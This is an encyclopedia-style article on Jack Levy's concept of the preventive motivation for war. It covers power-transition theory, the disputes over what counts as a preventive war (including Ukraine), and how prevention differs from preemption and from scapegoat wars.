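# Jack Levy's preventive motivation for war and windows of opportunity

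## Why a state might choose war while it is still strong

In international relations, the preventive motivation for war is the incentive to fight now that arises when leaders expect their state's military power to decline relative to a rising adversary and fear the consequences. States acted on this incentive long before the term existed. In 1987 the political scientist Jack Levy defined it in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* and distinguished it from other reasons for striking early.

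Preventive war seems odd at first, because the leaders who start it accept deaths, expense and the risk of defeat now to avoid a danger that may never arrive. The rival's growth could stall, or its government could fall or turn out to want nothing worth fighting over. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor who several times blocked his generals' demands for such a war, said that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death", a line that Levy quotes with some sympathy in *Preventive War* (2011). The American strategist Bernard Brodie doubted that politicians had the temperament for it, because they do not normally stake everything now on a speculative gain many years off.

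But waiting is also risky. In the same article, Levy describes leaders of a weakening state as having reason to fear that their bargaining position will erode and that, if war comes anyway, they will fight it on worse terms. The rival may also demand more as its army grows, so that a concession over a border this year leads to a larger demand three years later. Such leaders compare a war they can probably win now with a future in which they may have to choose between losing a war and giving way without one. The immediate dispute, over a province or a treaty, is secondary, and the same leaders might have let it pass if they had expected to stay ahead.

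### Relative power and decline

In this literature, power means chiefly military strength, together with the economy and population a state can use to build more of it. Power is relative, so even an army of half a million is small next to one of three million. Decline is therefore relative too. Levy points out that a state whose capabilities are growing in absolute terms may still have a reason for preventive action if its adversary is growing faster.

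Suppose one state has 100 units of military power, growing by 2 per cent a year, while its rival has 60 units, growing by 6 per cent.

| Year | First state | Rival | First state's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 122 | 107 | 53% |
| 14 | 132 | 136 | 49% |
| 20 | 149 | 192 | 44% |

The first state never loses strength, and after twenty years it is almost 50 percent stronger than at the start. It is still the declining state of the pair because its rival, the rising state, grows faster and overtakes it during the fourteenth year. Scholars call this overtaking a power transition.

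The declining state suffers much of the damage earlier. By year 10 its lead has fallen from 40 units to about 14, and it has to take seriously demands that it would have ignored at the outset. Levy therefore holds that a limited shift in power can provoke an attack even when nobody expects the rival to catch up, although he thinks complete transitions are more dangerous.

Power can also jump suddenly, in a step-level shift. If the rival in the example acquired a new weapon in year 3 that doubled its strength, it would go from about 71 units to 143 against the first state's 106, and a transition that should have taken more than a decade would happen at once. Such shifts can have other causes. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Japanese leaders had watched Russia build the trans-Siberian railway, which would let Russia move far more troops to East Asia. Egypt's purchase of Czechoslovak arms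 in 1955 had a similar effect on Israeli calculations. Yearly figures for armies, economies and populations track gradual change well enough, but statistical studies that rely on them largely miss jumps like these.

Leaders have to estimate their own strength and the rival's, both now and in ten years, so they never have information as clear as the table. They act on the decline they perceive, whether or not it is real. Power also has several components, and leaders may focus on different ones. As Germany rearmed in the mid-1930s, Levy notes, French leaders worried most about its army and British leaders about its air force.

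### Who starts the war

The idea that shifting power causes war was already very old when Levy took up the subject. Thucydides, the Athenian historian who lived through the Peloponnesian War of 431 to 404 BC, thought its real cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this aroused in Sparta, rather than the disputes that set it off. Sparta was the established military power in Greece, and Athens had built a naval empire within two generations. In Thucydides' account, Sparta's Corinthian allies warned the Spartan assembly against further delay, while Archidamus, one of Sparta's two kings, argued for caution and time to prepare. The assembly voted that Athens had broken the peace. The account contains all three elements that an essay in Military Strategy Magazine identifies as recurring in later cases: shifting power, fear of the future, and strong voices warning of what will happen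 if nobody acts.

Modern theorists agreed that shifts in power between states were dangerous but disagreed about which side would attack. A.F.K. Organski, whose textbook *World Politics* first appeared in 1958, expected the challenger to attack. He rejected the older view that an even balance of power keeps the peace, and thought near-equality was the dangerous condition. He argued that the strongest state arranges the international order to suit itself and its friends, so a country that industrialises later finds the rules already written and the benefits already shared out. In his theory, if that country grows strong enough to contest the order and is dissatisfied enough to want to, it fights to change it, while the dominant state mostly defends what it has.

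Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), also began with uneven growth but gave the leading state a more active role. As its relative position weakens, the state can try to find new resources, cut back its commitments, or attack the challenger while the leader still has the military advantage. Gilpin thus allowed for a war started by the declining leader, which Organski's theory had little room for.

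Organski's version, unlike Gilpin's, has trouble explaining why a rising state would fight now if it will be stronger each year. The state could wait and perhaps get much of what it wants without a war. Organski and the political scientist William Thompson had suggested that a rapid rise might make the challenger more eager for war. Levy granted that it might, but judged this effect less important than the alarm that a narrowing gap causes in the stronger state.

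Levy also drew on psychological experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people choose between a sure thing and a gamble. Most people prefer a certain gain to a gamble that would pay perhaps 20 or 30 per cent more on average, but most prefer to gamble when faced with a certain loss, even if the gamble would lose more on average. If leaders behave the same way, those of a rising state should avoid risky wars because they have a nearly certain gain ahead of them, and those of a declining state should be readier to take the chance. This evidence is only suggestive, as Levy acknowledged, because the subjects were individuals making small, well-defined choices with known odds, whereas a cabinet deciding on war does not know the odds.

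Levy only partly agreed with Gilpin, who wrote about the dominant state of an entire international system. For Levy, any state that is losing ground to a particular adversary can feel the preventive motivation, even if leading states feel it more often. Which state counts as the leader also depends on how large an area one considers. His example is the Pacific in 1941, when the United States and Japan each had some reason to think it was the one in decline. American officials could see an expanding Japan eroding their country's global position, while Japanese leaders could see the United States eroding their dominance in East Asia.

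DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assessed four decades of research on Organski's theory. They used the standards of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked whether successive changes to a theory lead to new discoveries or merely protect it from contrary evidence. They counted several developments as progress, including Douglas Lemke's extension of Organski's theory from the world's great powers to smaller regional hierarchies, each with its own dominant state.

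A challenger's ambition and a dominant state's fear do not always lead to war. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century, and the two did not fight. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union, or later China, to stop it from building nuclear weapons. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), Randall Schweller noted that by the strict logic of power politics, a declining dominant state should attack its challenger out of prudence, yet power shifts have only sometimes ended in war.

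Whether a declining state chooses war depends partly on its alternatives. It can look for allies, or try to revive its economy to reverse the decline. Levy suspected that great powers would be reluctant to rely on allies for their long-term security, since alliances shift with domestic politics and personalities and do not remove the source of the threat. Economic revival addresses the decline itself, but it takes years, so it suits a state that is not yet close to danger. He offered this as a working hypothesis and set the alternatives aside for the time being to study the motive for war by itself.

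### Levy and his writings on prevention

Levy's curriculum vitae (2023) lists a physics degree from Harvey Mudd College in 1970, a doctorate in political science from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1976, and posts at the universities of Texas and Minnesota before he moved to Rutgers University in 1989. His dissertation examined military power, alliances and technology as causes of war among the great powers, and his first book, in 1983, covered great-power war from 1495 to 1975. His 1987 article came out of a fellowship at Stanford University's centre for international security and arms control. His work on prevention draws on all four of the main interests listed by Columbia University's Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, where he is also a senior research scholar: the causes of interstate war, foreign policy decisions, political psychology and qualitative methods.

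It also has a long gap in it. Between 1987 and the winter of 2001–02, Rutgers University's *Publications* page for Levy shows no article with prevention in its title; he was writing about the psychology of risk, the crisis of July 1914 and trade between enemies. The main works on the subject are these:

- 1987, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*. Levy defines the motive, separates it from its neighbours and proposes what makes it stronger or weaker.
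- 2001–02, *Democracy and Preventive War*, with Joseph Gochal. This is a close study of Israel's decision to attack Egypt in 1956. It bears directly on Schweller's claim that no democracy had ever begun a preventive war.
- 2007, *The Preventive War that Never Happened*, with Norrin Ripsman. The two ask why Britain and France did not strike Germany in the 1930s while they were still ahead. For Britain, they found, the critical factor was an expectation that Germany's advantage would be temporary.
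- 2008, *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*. Levy (2008), in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, his presidential address to the International Studies Association, returned to the question of democracies and judged Schweller's claim too strong. He also objected to "preventive war" as the name for a type of war.
- 2011, *Preventive War: Concept and Propositions*. A short restatement of the definition and the hypotheses, with more attention to sudden jumps in power and a list of questions that nobody had yet answered.
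- 2014, a chapter on the outbreak of the First World War. Levy (2014), in *The Sources of Preventive Logic in German Decision-making in 1914*, took up the case to which writers on prevention return most often.
- 2017, *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target*, with the historian William Mulligan. Most case studies had looked only at the state that attacks. In 2011 Levy had asked why Russian leaders, if Germany had such a strong motive to fight before Russia grew stronger, chose to confront it in 1914 when they could have played for time. This article turns to the Russian side.

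## The preventive motivation as a cause of war, not a kind of war

In 1987 Levy defined the preventive motivation by its place in a chain of causes. A change in relative power comes first and war may come last. The motivation lies between them, in what leaders make of the change. Social scientists call such a link an intervening variable, meaning something that one factor helps to produce and that then helps to produce the outcome. The chain runs as follows:

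1. A rival's military power, or the economy and population behind it, grows faster than the state's own.
2. The state's leaders see this and expect it to continue.
3. They fear the consequences: less leverage in future disputes, larger demands from the rival, or a later war on worse terms.
4. They may decide to use force while they still have the advantage.

Any step between a rival's growth and a preventive war may fail to occur. Leaders may overlook the growth or expect the rival's advantage to be temporary. They may let another country overtake them because its intentions do not worry them. Even frightened leaders may judge that a war would do them too much harm, or that an alliance would protect them well enough. Two governments can therefore face the same military and industrial balance while only one has a motive to fight.

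Leaders can have the preventive motive without thinking that war is certain. The political scientist Scott Silverstone describes preventive war as a choice to fight now rather than fight a seemingly inevitable war later. Levy's concept is broader, because leaders who expect to keep the peace may still fear the concessions they would have to make to keep it. He treats the probability of a future war as a factor that strengthens or weakens the motive, and he suspects that statesmen who call a war inevitable mean that it is very likely.

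### Fears that turn out to be wrong

Levy argued that a motive belongs to the person who has it, so his definition depends only on the preventer's perceptions, not on the target's real intentions. The German historian Fritz Fischer, who blamed Germany for the First World War, had used a stricter definition. He counted a war as preventive only if the attacker thought war inevitable and the target really did intend to attack within a few years. Levy called this very restrictive and self-serving, because if Germany's enemies had no plan to attack, Germany's war could not be preventive, and Fischer's charge of unprovoked aggression followed almost automatically.

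Two states can both have the preventive motive at the same time. The United States and Japan may have had it in 1941, when they were judging power over different areas. Misjudgement can have the same effect. Levy offers the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as a possible example. French leaders feared a rising Prussia, while Prussian leaders worried about reforms to the French army, so at least one side had probably misread the trend.

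In an extract from *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) carried by Russia Matters, the MIT political scientist Barry Posen expects a declining state's fears to have "some basis in fact". He argues that Russia's did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, because Ukrainian membership of NATO would have brought the alliance's forces to a long stretch of Russia's border. His requirement makes most sense as a rule of evidence, since outsiders can rarely observe what leaders believe and can more easily credit a fear when there was something to be afraid of. But leaders can sincerely believe in a threat that does not exist, and they can also ignore a real one or go to war for some other reason while it is there.

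### What is wrong with the label

Levy treats prevention as a motivation for war. He thinks most writers on the subject are mistaken to speak of "preventive wars" as a type, like civil or naval wars. "War" names an outcome and "preventive" names one reason for it, so the phrase combines cause and effect. A researcher who classifies wars as preventive or not has already decided what caused them, and cannot then use the classification to find out how often decline leads to war.

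Calling a war "preventive" is misleading partly because wars seldom have only one cause. Leaders may want territory or plunder, and Levy points out that this incentive would exist even if the balance of power were perfectly stable. They may also hope that a war will distract the public from trouble at home. That motive is especially hard to separate from the preventive one because economic decline can both weaken an army and stir up unrest, so Levy expected the two to appear together often.

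There is also no rule for how important the preventive motive must be for a war to count as preventive. Even if historians agree that a cabinet went to war partly from fear of a growing neighbour, partly to seize a province and partly under pressure from an ally, some will call it a preventive war and others will not.

In his 2011 article, Levy tries to find a rule for using the label "preventive war" by asking what kind of condition the motive was. If the preventive motivation were sufficient for some war, meaning that it would have brought about the war whatever else was true, Levy would accept the label, since there would be nothing else to explain. He can think of no such case, which is not surprising because a government normally needs much else before it attacks, such as a plan that seems likely to work and enough support at home.

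A necessary condition for a war is one without which the war would not have happened. The preventive motive may well have been necessary for particular wars, but so may several other things. Calling such a war "preventive" therefore explains little about why it happened. Levy's example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, the Sinai War, where he finds that the preventive motive was only one of the necessary conditions. Finkel (2024) reports that the Israeli scholar Avi Kober used Sinai as his main example of a preventive war, though there were other reasons for it.

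The preventive motive may also have made war more likely without being either necessary or sufficient for it. In 1987 Levy called the motive a "contributory cause", a general term that covers both this weaker role and the stronger one, in which the war could not have happened without the motive.

The distinction affects which cases a researcher should study. To learn whether fear of decline is sufficient for war, a researcher has to examine states that feared decline and count those that stayed at peace. To learn whether it is necessary, the researcher has to look for wars that began without it, including wars between states whose relative power was not changing. Levy noted that a complete analysis would need such cases. Lake and Wan (2025) make a related criticism of older research on war in general, where scholars who found a motive treated it as a sufficient explanation. Most of that research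 covered only wars that had occurred. When scholars later included all pairs of states that could have fought, they found that war was quite rare.

Levy prefers to speak of the preventive motivation or preventive logic as a cause of war, and of a preventive war strategy when leaders act on it. He keeps "preventive war" as shorthand because the phrase is too well established to drop. He uses it for both the strategy and a war whose primary cause was the preventive motivation.

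The second sense brings back much of the original problem. If two conditions were both necessary for a war, removing either would have prevented it, so historians cannot use necessity to decide which was primary. One might choose the condition that had changed most recently, and another the one that ministers discussed most. Calling a strategy preventive is safer because it requires only a judgement about what leaders were trying to do, not about what else was needed for war.

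### The dispute over Ukraine

In his article, Posen lists China's intervention in Korea in 1950, Israel's attack in 1956 and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as notable preventive wars, and argues that the invasion of Ukraine fits the same logic. He was more guarded about the label in an interview for International Security's podcast episode *Putin's Preventive War* (2025). He described the Korean case there as a preventive war "or war in which preventive motives were strong", and said that one could not be completely sure the motive was primary.

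Levy declined to weigh the preventive motive against the others in the case of Ukraine. He suggested that fear of NATO's growing military ties with Ukraine pushed the country high up President Vladimir Putin's security agenda, but that something else was needed to lead him to go to war, perhaps a plan that seemed to promise a quick and easy victory. In Levy's terms, this explanation makes the motive a contributory cause, and it could be correct even if "preventive war" is a poor description of the invasion.

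The political scientists James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor rejected the argument in *Correspondence* (2026), an exchange with Posen. They held that Ukraine was not on a path to NATO membership in 2021 and 2022, and that Putin had long wanted political control of a country he did not regard as a real nation. Posen replied that Putin had acted at least partly from a preventive motive, and that this war, like most, probably had several causes.

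Some of this disagreement is about facts, above all whether Russian leaders really feared what NATO might do. The rest is about what "preventive" means. Strong evidence of imperial ambition would count heavily against the claim that fear of decline was the primary cause. It would count much less against the claim that fear contributed, since a government can want to dominate its neighbour and also worry that it will soon be unable to.

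### Why the side that fires first may not be the preventer

Leaders with a strong preventive motivation want a war soon. In Levy's bargaining account, they would demand enormous concessions to call the war off and would make few or none themselves. But they do not necessarily want to be the ones who start it. Finkel reports that Kober thought preventive wars were rare partly because governments find it hard to convince people at home and abroad that such a war is self-defence. A government that can provoke its rival into moving first avoids much of this difficulty. In 1914, for instance, the German chancellor insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly because he believed that the Social Democrats would vote to fund only a defensive war.

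Levy's definition includes such a government, but Kober's does not, because Kober requires the state that fears the future to initiate the war. Levy's definition also makes the motive harder to detect. For example, a declining state might send an ultimatum to a rising one and move troops to the border. The rising state concludes that an attack is imminent and strikes first, which is preemption. An observer sees the same events whether the declining state's leaders blundered into the crisis or wanted a war to stop their rival's growth. Levy concludes that one cannot distinguish the two cases from behaviour alone and has to find out what the declining state's leaders wanted.

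Observers can also see a preventive motive where there was none. A government that wants conquest has good reason to say that its neighbour is growing dangerously strong and that war is coming anyway, so public speeches are weak evidence of a preventive motive. Private records from before the war are better evidence, especially if they show leaders comparing their chances now with their chances in a few years, or turning down a settlement that would have met their stated demands.

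Historians of recent wars seldom have such records. Posen therefore assumes the theory is valid and uses it to interpret incomplete facts. He reasons that if Russia acted preventively, its whole foreign policy establishment, not only Putin, should have seen a threat. Russian officials should have warned the other side, the feared change should have been a real prospect, and time to prevent it should have seemed to be running out. He finds evidence for all four.

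The method can show that a preventive explanation is plausible, but it is poor at ruling out alternatives. A government preparing a pretext would also issue warnings, and one that wanted conquest would also hurry if its target were getting stronger. Alarm that many officials shared for years is more useful evidence, because it is less likely to be one ruler's excuse. Posen does not try to explain why the war began when it did. He thinks the theory can show only that a state had a growing incentive to act.

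### How broad the definition should be

Levy limits preventive war to a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. Other scholars accept the better-now-than-later reasoning but want the definition to cover more dangers that leaders fear.

Renshon (2006), in *Why leaders choose war*, argues that the best way to understand a decision for preventive action is to study the leader who made it. As Levy reports, he defines prevention as action to forestall any grave threat to national security, and he counts a loss of status or prestige as such a threat. The 1956 war, in which Britain and Israel both attacked Egypt, shows how this definition differs from Levy's. Israel feared Egypt's growing army. Britain had little to fear from that army, but its leaders thought that losing control of the Suez Canal would ruin their country's standing in the Middle East. Israel's motive fits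 both definitions, while Britain's fits only Renshon's. His book includes chapters on the Suez crisis, Israel's strike against Iraq and the American invasion of 2003.

The historian Paul Schroeder (2011), in *Preventive Wars to Restore and Stabilize the International System*, broadens the definition in another direction. He agrees that preventive war is military action against a threat that leaders expect to become intolerable later. But he argues that states have sometimes feared a general collapse of international order, and the lawlessness and uncertainty it would bring, more than any rival's army. Such states fight mainly to restore that order rather than to destroy the opponent's forces. For example, several powers might attack a fairly weak country because it keeps breaking treaties on which they all depend.

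Levy replies that these definitions group too many different things together and make it harder to identify causes. The imagined treaty-breaker shows why. When a rival is gaining military power, knowing how fast it is growing, how far ahead it will get and whether the declining state could still win should help to predict whether the declining state attacks. This information is of little help in explaining a war against a weak country that is not gaining on anyone. A researcher who counted both wars as preventive could easily misjudge the effect of shifting power, because it would matter a great deal in some cases and not at all in others.

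This is a good argument for answering Levy's own question, whether and when decline leads to war. It is less persuasive as an account of why leaders ever strike early, since a prime minister may worry about prestige and military strength together and expect losing one to lead to losing the other. The boundary between military decline and other kinds is also less sharp than it looks. Levy's 1987 definition refers to military power "and potential", which covers economic decline when leaders fear its military effects. He still treats Japan's 1941 attack as a case of preventive logic, although Japanese leaders worried most about scarce resources and American economic strength.

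Levy's concept also covers threats to a state's allies and threats from more than one rival. A rising state may endanger a country's allies more than the country itself, as American officials feared Iraq would in 1990 and 2003. Several states may also pose a threat together, even if each would be manageable alone.

### Responses other than force

Alliances and economic revival, the alternatives that Levy set aside in 1987, serve the same aim as a preventive war. So do covert action, arms buildups and other ways of containing the rival. But Levy uses "preventive war" only for forceful military responses to military threats.

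In his doctoral dissertation, *Strategies of prevention*, Walker (2008) removes this restriction. He uses "preventive action" for policies ranging from doing nothing or giving in to the rival's demands, through containment and coercive diplomacy, to preventive war. He traces how Britain (1816–1914), Russia (1816–1997) and the United States (1816–1996) responded to relative decline, and finds that declining states tended to prefer non-military responses.

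Because Walker follows states through long periods of peace, he avoids the fault that Lake and Wan find in studies confined to wars. His finding is a useful warning against expecting decline to lead straight to an attack. His terminology is less helpful, because he says that preventive action is an attempt to stop the challenger's further rise, yet a state that gives in is not attempting that and may even be helping the challenger grow.

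Levy's restriction also lets researchers ask how the alternatives to war affect the decision to go to war. He expects a state with reliable allies, or a good chance of rebuilding its own strength, to have less incentive to attack. If alliances and invasions both counted as "prevention", researchers could find many cases of prevention without learning whether the alliances had made the invasions less likely.

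Levy lists covert action as a whole among the alternatives to preventive war, but it is the hardest item on his list to place. Agents who blow up a weapons factory to delay a rival's gain in power have used force, and may do the same damage as an air strike. Bribing an official to slow the factory down serves the same aim without force. Levy's criterion for preventive war, a forceful military response, would seem to separate the bombing from the bribe.

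## How prevention differs from preemption

Leaders wage preventive war because they fear decline and would rather fight now than later. They preempt when they believe that an enemy is about to attack and that striking first would help them. In RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, Karl Mueller and colleagues explain that preemptors want to strike first rather than second, while preventers want to fight sooner rather than later.

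| | Prevention | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A shift in power towards a rival | An attack that seems imminent |
| Time scale | Usually years | Days or weeks |
| Aim | To stop or limit the state's own decline | To gain the first blow or deny it to the enemy |
| Does the actor want war? | Yes, in the short term | Usually not |
| Frequency | Fairly common | Very rare |
| Legal standing | Usually unlawful | Generally lawful as self-defence |

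Levy applies the distinction between prevention and preemption to attacks of any scale, from a single raid to all-out war. Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor counts as preventive, for example, and the war it began in 1967 counts as preemptive.

The time scale affects what leaders need to know. A preemptor faces forces that already exist and must judge whether the enemy has decided to use them, which is hard because an army preparing to defend itself can look much like one preparing to attack. A preventer must forecast forces that the rival may not build for years. The RAND researchers think a preventer may find intentions easier to judge, because it relies on a general view of the rival and needs no evidence of a particular plan. It may believe, for example, that the rival's ideology makes it aggressive. But such a view is hard to disprove, and leaders may hold it for years while the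 rival does nothing hostile.

Whether the actor wants war matters most in a crisis. A preemptor would lose its reason to strike if the enemy pulled back its troops and convinced it that no attack was coming. The withdrawal would do little to satisfy a preventer, because its rival would still be growing stronger. Levy argues that preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice. He still thinks the preemptive motive is generally stronger, and that a state with both motives is especially dangerous.

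### Israel in 1967 and 1973

The Six-Day War is the standard example of preemption. In May 1967 Egypt moved between 50,000 and 80,000 troops into the Sinai peninsula, on Israel's border, and by early June a defence treaty linked all of Israel's neighbours except Lebanon. On 5 June Israel's air force attacked air bases in Egypt, Syria and Jordan and destroyed about 80 per cent of their warplanes on the ground. In a decision drafted by the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, the Israeli cabinet stated that the three countries' armies had taken up positions for an attack on several fronts that threatened Israel's existence. Striking first was valuable because aircraft are far easier to destroy on the ground than in flight.

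Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, disputes this reading. He sets three necessary conditions for a preemptive war:

- There is an acute crisis, with both sides' forces on high alert.
- Both sides have offensive weapons that are vulnerable to attack.
- Their offensive capabilities are roughly equal.

Kurtulus concludes that 1967 did not meet all of his conditions for preemption. He prefers to test material conditions because researchers can seldom see how a cabinet reached its decision, and because leaders have an incentive to present an aggressive surprise attack as preemption. If a government attacks because it mistakenly believes its enemy is about to attack, he calls the result an unintentional war.

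Levy defines the preventive motive by what leaders believe, and it would be odd to define preemption differently. By that standard, Israel preempted if its leaders sincerely expected an attack, even if Egypt had not decided on one. The requirement that the two states be roughly equal in power is also doubtful, since a weak state that expects a stronger one to attack may have good reason to strike first. But Kurtulus is right to be wary of the evidence, because the cabinet would probably have described the threat as imminent in its decision even if some ministers did not believe it was.

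Six years later Israel had clearer evidence of an attack and chose not to strike first. On the morning of 6 October 1973 its leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to bomb first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, because she expected to need American help and feared losing it if Israel appeared to have started the war. The RAND study cites this decision as a case in which political damage abroad outweighed even a considerable military advantage.

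Its framework for such decisions has two variables: how certain leaders are that the enemy will attack if they do not, and how much better off they would be if they struck first. Israel's leaders were at least as certain in 1973 as in 1967, but they judged striking first to be less worthwhile because of its political drawbacks. So leaders may decide not to preempt even when they firmly believe an attack is coming.

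Relative strength also affects whether a state preempts. Levy argues that when both sides in a crisis are considering preemption, the stronger one may do better to let its enemy strike first, citing Israel in 1973 as his example. The territory Israel had captured in 1967, including Sinai, also gave it room to absorb an attack. A weaker state can rarely risk waiting. Outsiders therefore tend to see its preemption as more legitimate, which reduces the political damage and makes preemption more likely.

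### How often states preempt

During the Cold War, strategists worried that the United States or the Soviet Union might launch its nuclear weapons in a crisis for fear that the other was about to do so. Preemptive wars have been very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected its enemy to attack soon. This excludes wars in which such fear was only a minor cause and wars in which the feared attack was years away.

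Reiter found only three preemptive wars between states since 1815: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War. Such wars are rare partly because rivals are seldom certain whether the other side is mobilising to attack or to defend itself, according to an essay from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York.

Scholars have disputed all three cases. Levy doubts that 1914 belongs on the list because he thinks German leaders wanted war to block Russia's rise. They also insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, which a government mainly concerned with moving before its enemy would hardly have done.

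In *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera makes the best argument for counting 1914 as a case of preemption. He treats mobilisation as a first move if it sets off events that lead to war. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Many officials thought a state could hide its mobilisation for a short but useful time, and several governments took some of their measures in secret. Van Evera infers that Russia and France mobilised partly to get ahead of their enemies, although he concedes that direct evidence of their motives is scarce.

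Levy and Van Evera could both be right about the motives. Russia and France may have hurried because they feared falling behind, while German leaders may have wanted war for preventive reasons. Reiter's criterion, however, concerns the main cause. If German leaders wanted war in any case, the rush to mobilise does more to explain why it came so quickly than why it happened.

China's intervention in the Korean War is a similar case. Reiter counts it as preemptive, while Posen lists it among the notable preventive wars. In his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera attributes it to fear that American forces would invade Manchuria, the Chinese region bordering Korea. Chinese leaders may have feared both an invasion within weeks, which would make the intervention preemptive, and what the United States could do from a conquered Korea in later years, which would make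 it preventive.

Preventive wars are more common than preemptive ones, though scholars disagree about how much more. In *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, the political scientist Dan Lindley counts 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars and estimates that 29 per cent of them, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. The share ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the classification rules. If only three were preemptive, as Reiter found, about 20 were preventive, although Lindley and Reiter used different lists of wars.

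The strategist Colin Gray goes much further, arguing in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007) that it is difficult to find any war in which prevention was not a motive. Much of the difference probably comes from the problem Levy identified with the label "preventive war", which is that a motive can be present in most wars but be the main cause of few.

Nuclear war may also differ from other wars in that preemption is more likely than prevention. Levy cites the political scientist Richard Betts's judgement that for most of the nuclear age the likelihood of preventive war was close to zero, while that of preemption was considerably higher. A government might well refuse to start a nuclear war over a danger ten years away, but be tempted to fire if it thought enemy missiles were about to destroy its own.

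### Does preemption need two frightened sides?

Van Evera and the political scientist Jack Snyder distinguished prevention from preemption differently. They held that both sides have an incentive to preempt, since each would gain by moving first, while only the declining state has an incentive for preventive war. Levy replied that they were "wrong on both counts".

Van Evera argues that moving first gains a state little unless it can mobilise or attack in secret, the secret move shifts the balance of forces in its favour, and the improved balance lets it take or hold more territory. In his lecture notes, he adds that whenever one state would gain by striking first, its opponent would gain by striking even earlier to deny it that advantage.

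The incentive to preempt is often mutual, but not always. Suppose state A parks its aircraft in the open and state B keeps its aircraft in hardened shelters. B could destroy A's air force in a surprise raid, but A could not destroy B's. A would do better to disperse its aircraft than to attack, so only B has a military reason to strike first. The political consequences of striking first can also remove one side's incentive, as they did for Israel in 1973.

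Levy also objects that prevention can be mutual, as it may have been between the United States and Japan in 1941. His definitions work better in all these cases because they depend on what each government fears, so an observer can classify one side's motive without assuming anything about the other's.

Van Evera's account still helps explain why crises sometimes get out of control. When both sides see a gain in moving first, each has reason to hide its plans and grievances, which makes it harder for the other to judge how close war is. He thinks that real first-move advantages are very rare but that states often imagine them.

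### Where the line blurs

Prevention starts to resemble preemption when a state has little time left to improve its position. A declining state with ten years' warning can try the alternatives to war, but one with two months' warning can do little except fight or give way. Levy expects a stronger incentive to attack as this time runs out, even if nobody thinks the rival is about to attack.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba that were a long-term threat to the United States. American leaders thought they might have to bomb the missiles within days, before crews could make them ready to fire. The RAND researchers point out that the crisis combined the kind of danger typical of prevention with the kind of deadline typical of preemption.

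Attacks prompted by a hostile coalition are similarly hard to classify as preventive or preemptive. When two rivals join forces, power shifts against their target, so an attack to forestall the alliance looks preventive. But states often form coalitions in order to fight, and a completed alliance may mean that war is near. In Levy's examples, Frederick the Great of Prussia began the Seven Years' War in 1756 before the coalition he feared had formed, while France started the Revolutionary Wars after its enemies had combined. The more certain the coalition, the more the situation resembles preemption, and the less Levy expects his hypotheses about prevention to apply.

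Because of such cases, the RAND researchers place prevention and preemption at opposite ends of a continuum they call "anticipatory attack". They exclude attacks by a state that simply wants conquest and strikes when its victim is weak. They also think the label may not matter much in borderline cases. That is reasonable for a military planner, who has to weigh striking against waiting in either case. But the motive matters a good deal to the state that might be attacked, because it affects whether pulling back troops would help.

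### Wars to ease trouble at home

Leaders in political trouble may also want a war soon, to unite the public behind them or distract it from problems at home. Political scientists call this the scapegoat motive. Levy's *Domestic Politics and War* (1988) reviewed it along with other theories that trace wars to politics inside states.

The idea is much older. Levy and Mabe's *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* cites Thucydides, who thought that the politician Alcibiades promoted Athens's expedition against Sicily in 415 BC partly to advance his own career. It also quotes the French jurist Jean Bodin, who recommended finding a common enemy as the best protection against rebellion and civil war.

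A leader with a scapegoat motive fears losing office or control of the country. The foreign opponent does not have to be growing stronger or preparing to attack. A weak opponent may even be preferable, because a quick victory is popular. A well-publicized crisis short of war may also be enough, whereas a leader with a preventive motive gains little from such a crisis unless it weakens the rival.

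Domestic trouble can still produce a preventive motive if it weakens the army. Before 1914 the Austrian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, feared that conflict among the empire's nationalities was dividing his troops, and that they would soon refuse to fight for its Germans and Magyars. Levy recounts that Conrad asked whether Austria should wait until France and Russia were ready to attack together or settle the matter earlier. His argument was preventive because he was worried about fighting strength. If he had wanted war because victory would quieten the nationalists, he would have had a scapegoat motive.

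### Why governments call prevention preemption

The legal difference rests largely on imminence. In 1837 British troops crossed from Canada into the United States in what became known as the *Caroline* case. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still treat his words as the classic test of when a state may strike before its enemy does. A preemptive attack can meet this test, but a war to stop a rival growing stronger over five years cannot, because the state has time to deliberate.

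Some writers would relax the imminence test. Gray contrasts Webster with Elihu Root, another American lawyer, who argued in 1914 that a state must be free to act early enough to protect itself. Gray points out that this in effect permits preventive war. He considers preventive action "legal enough" under the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but admits that his interpretation would leave no legal limit on a state's right to use force. That is a strong reason to require some imminence.

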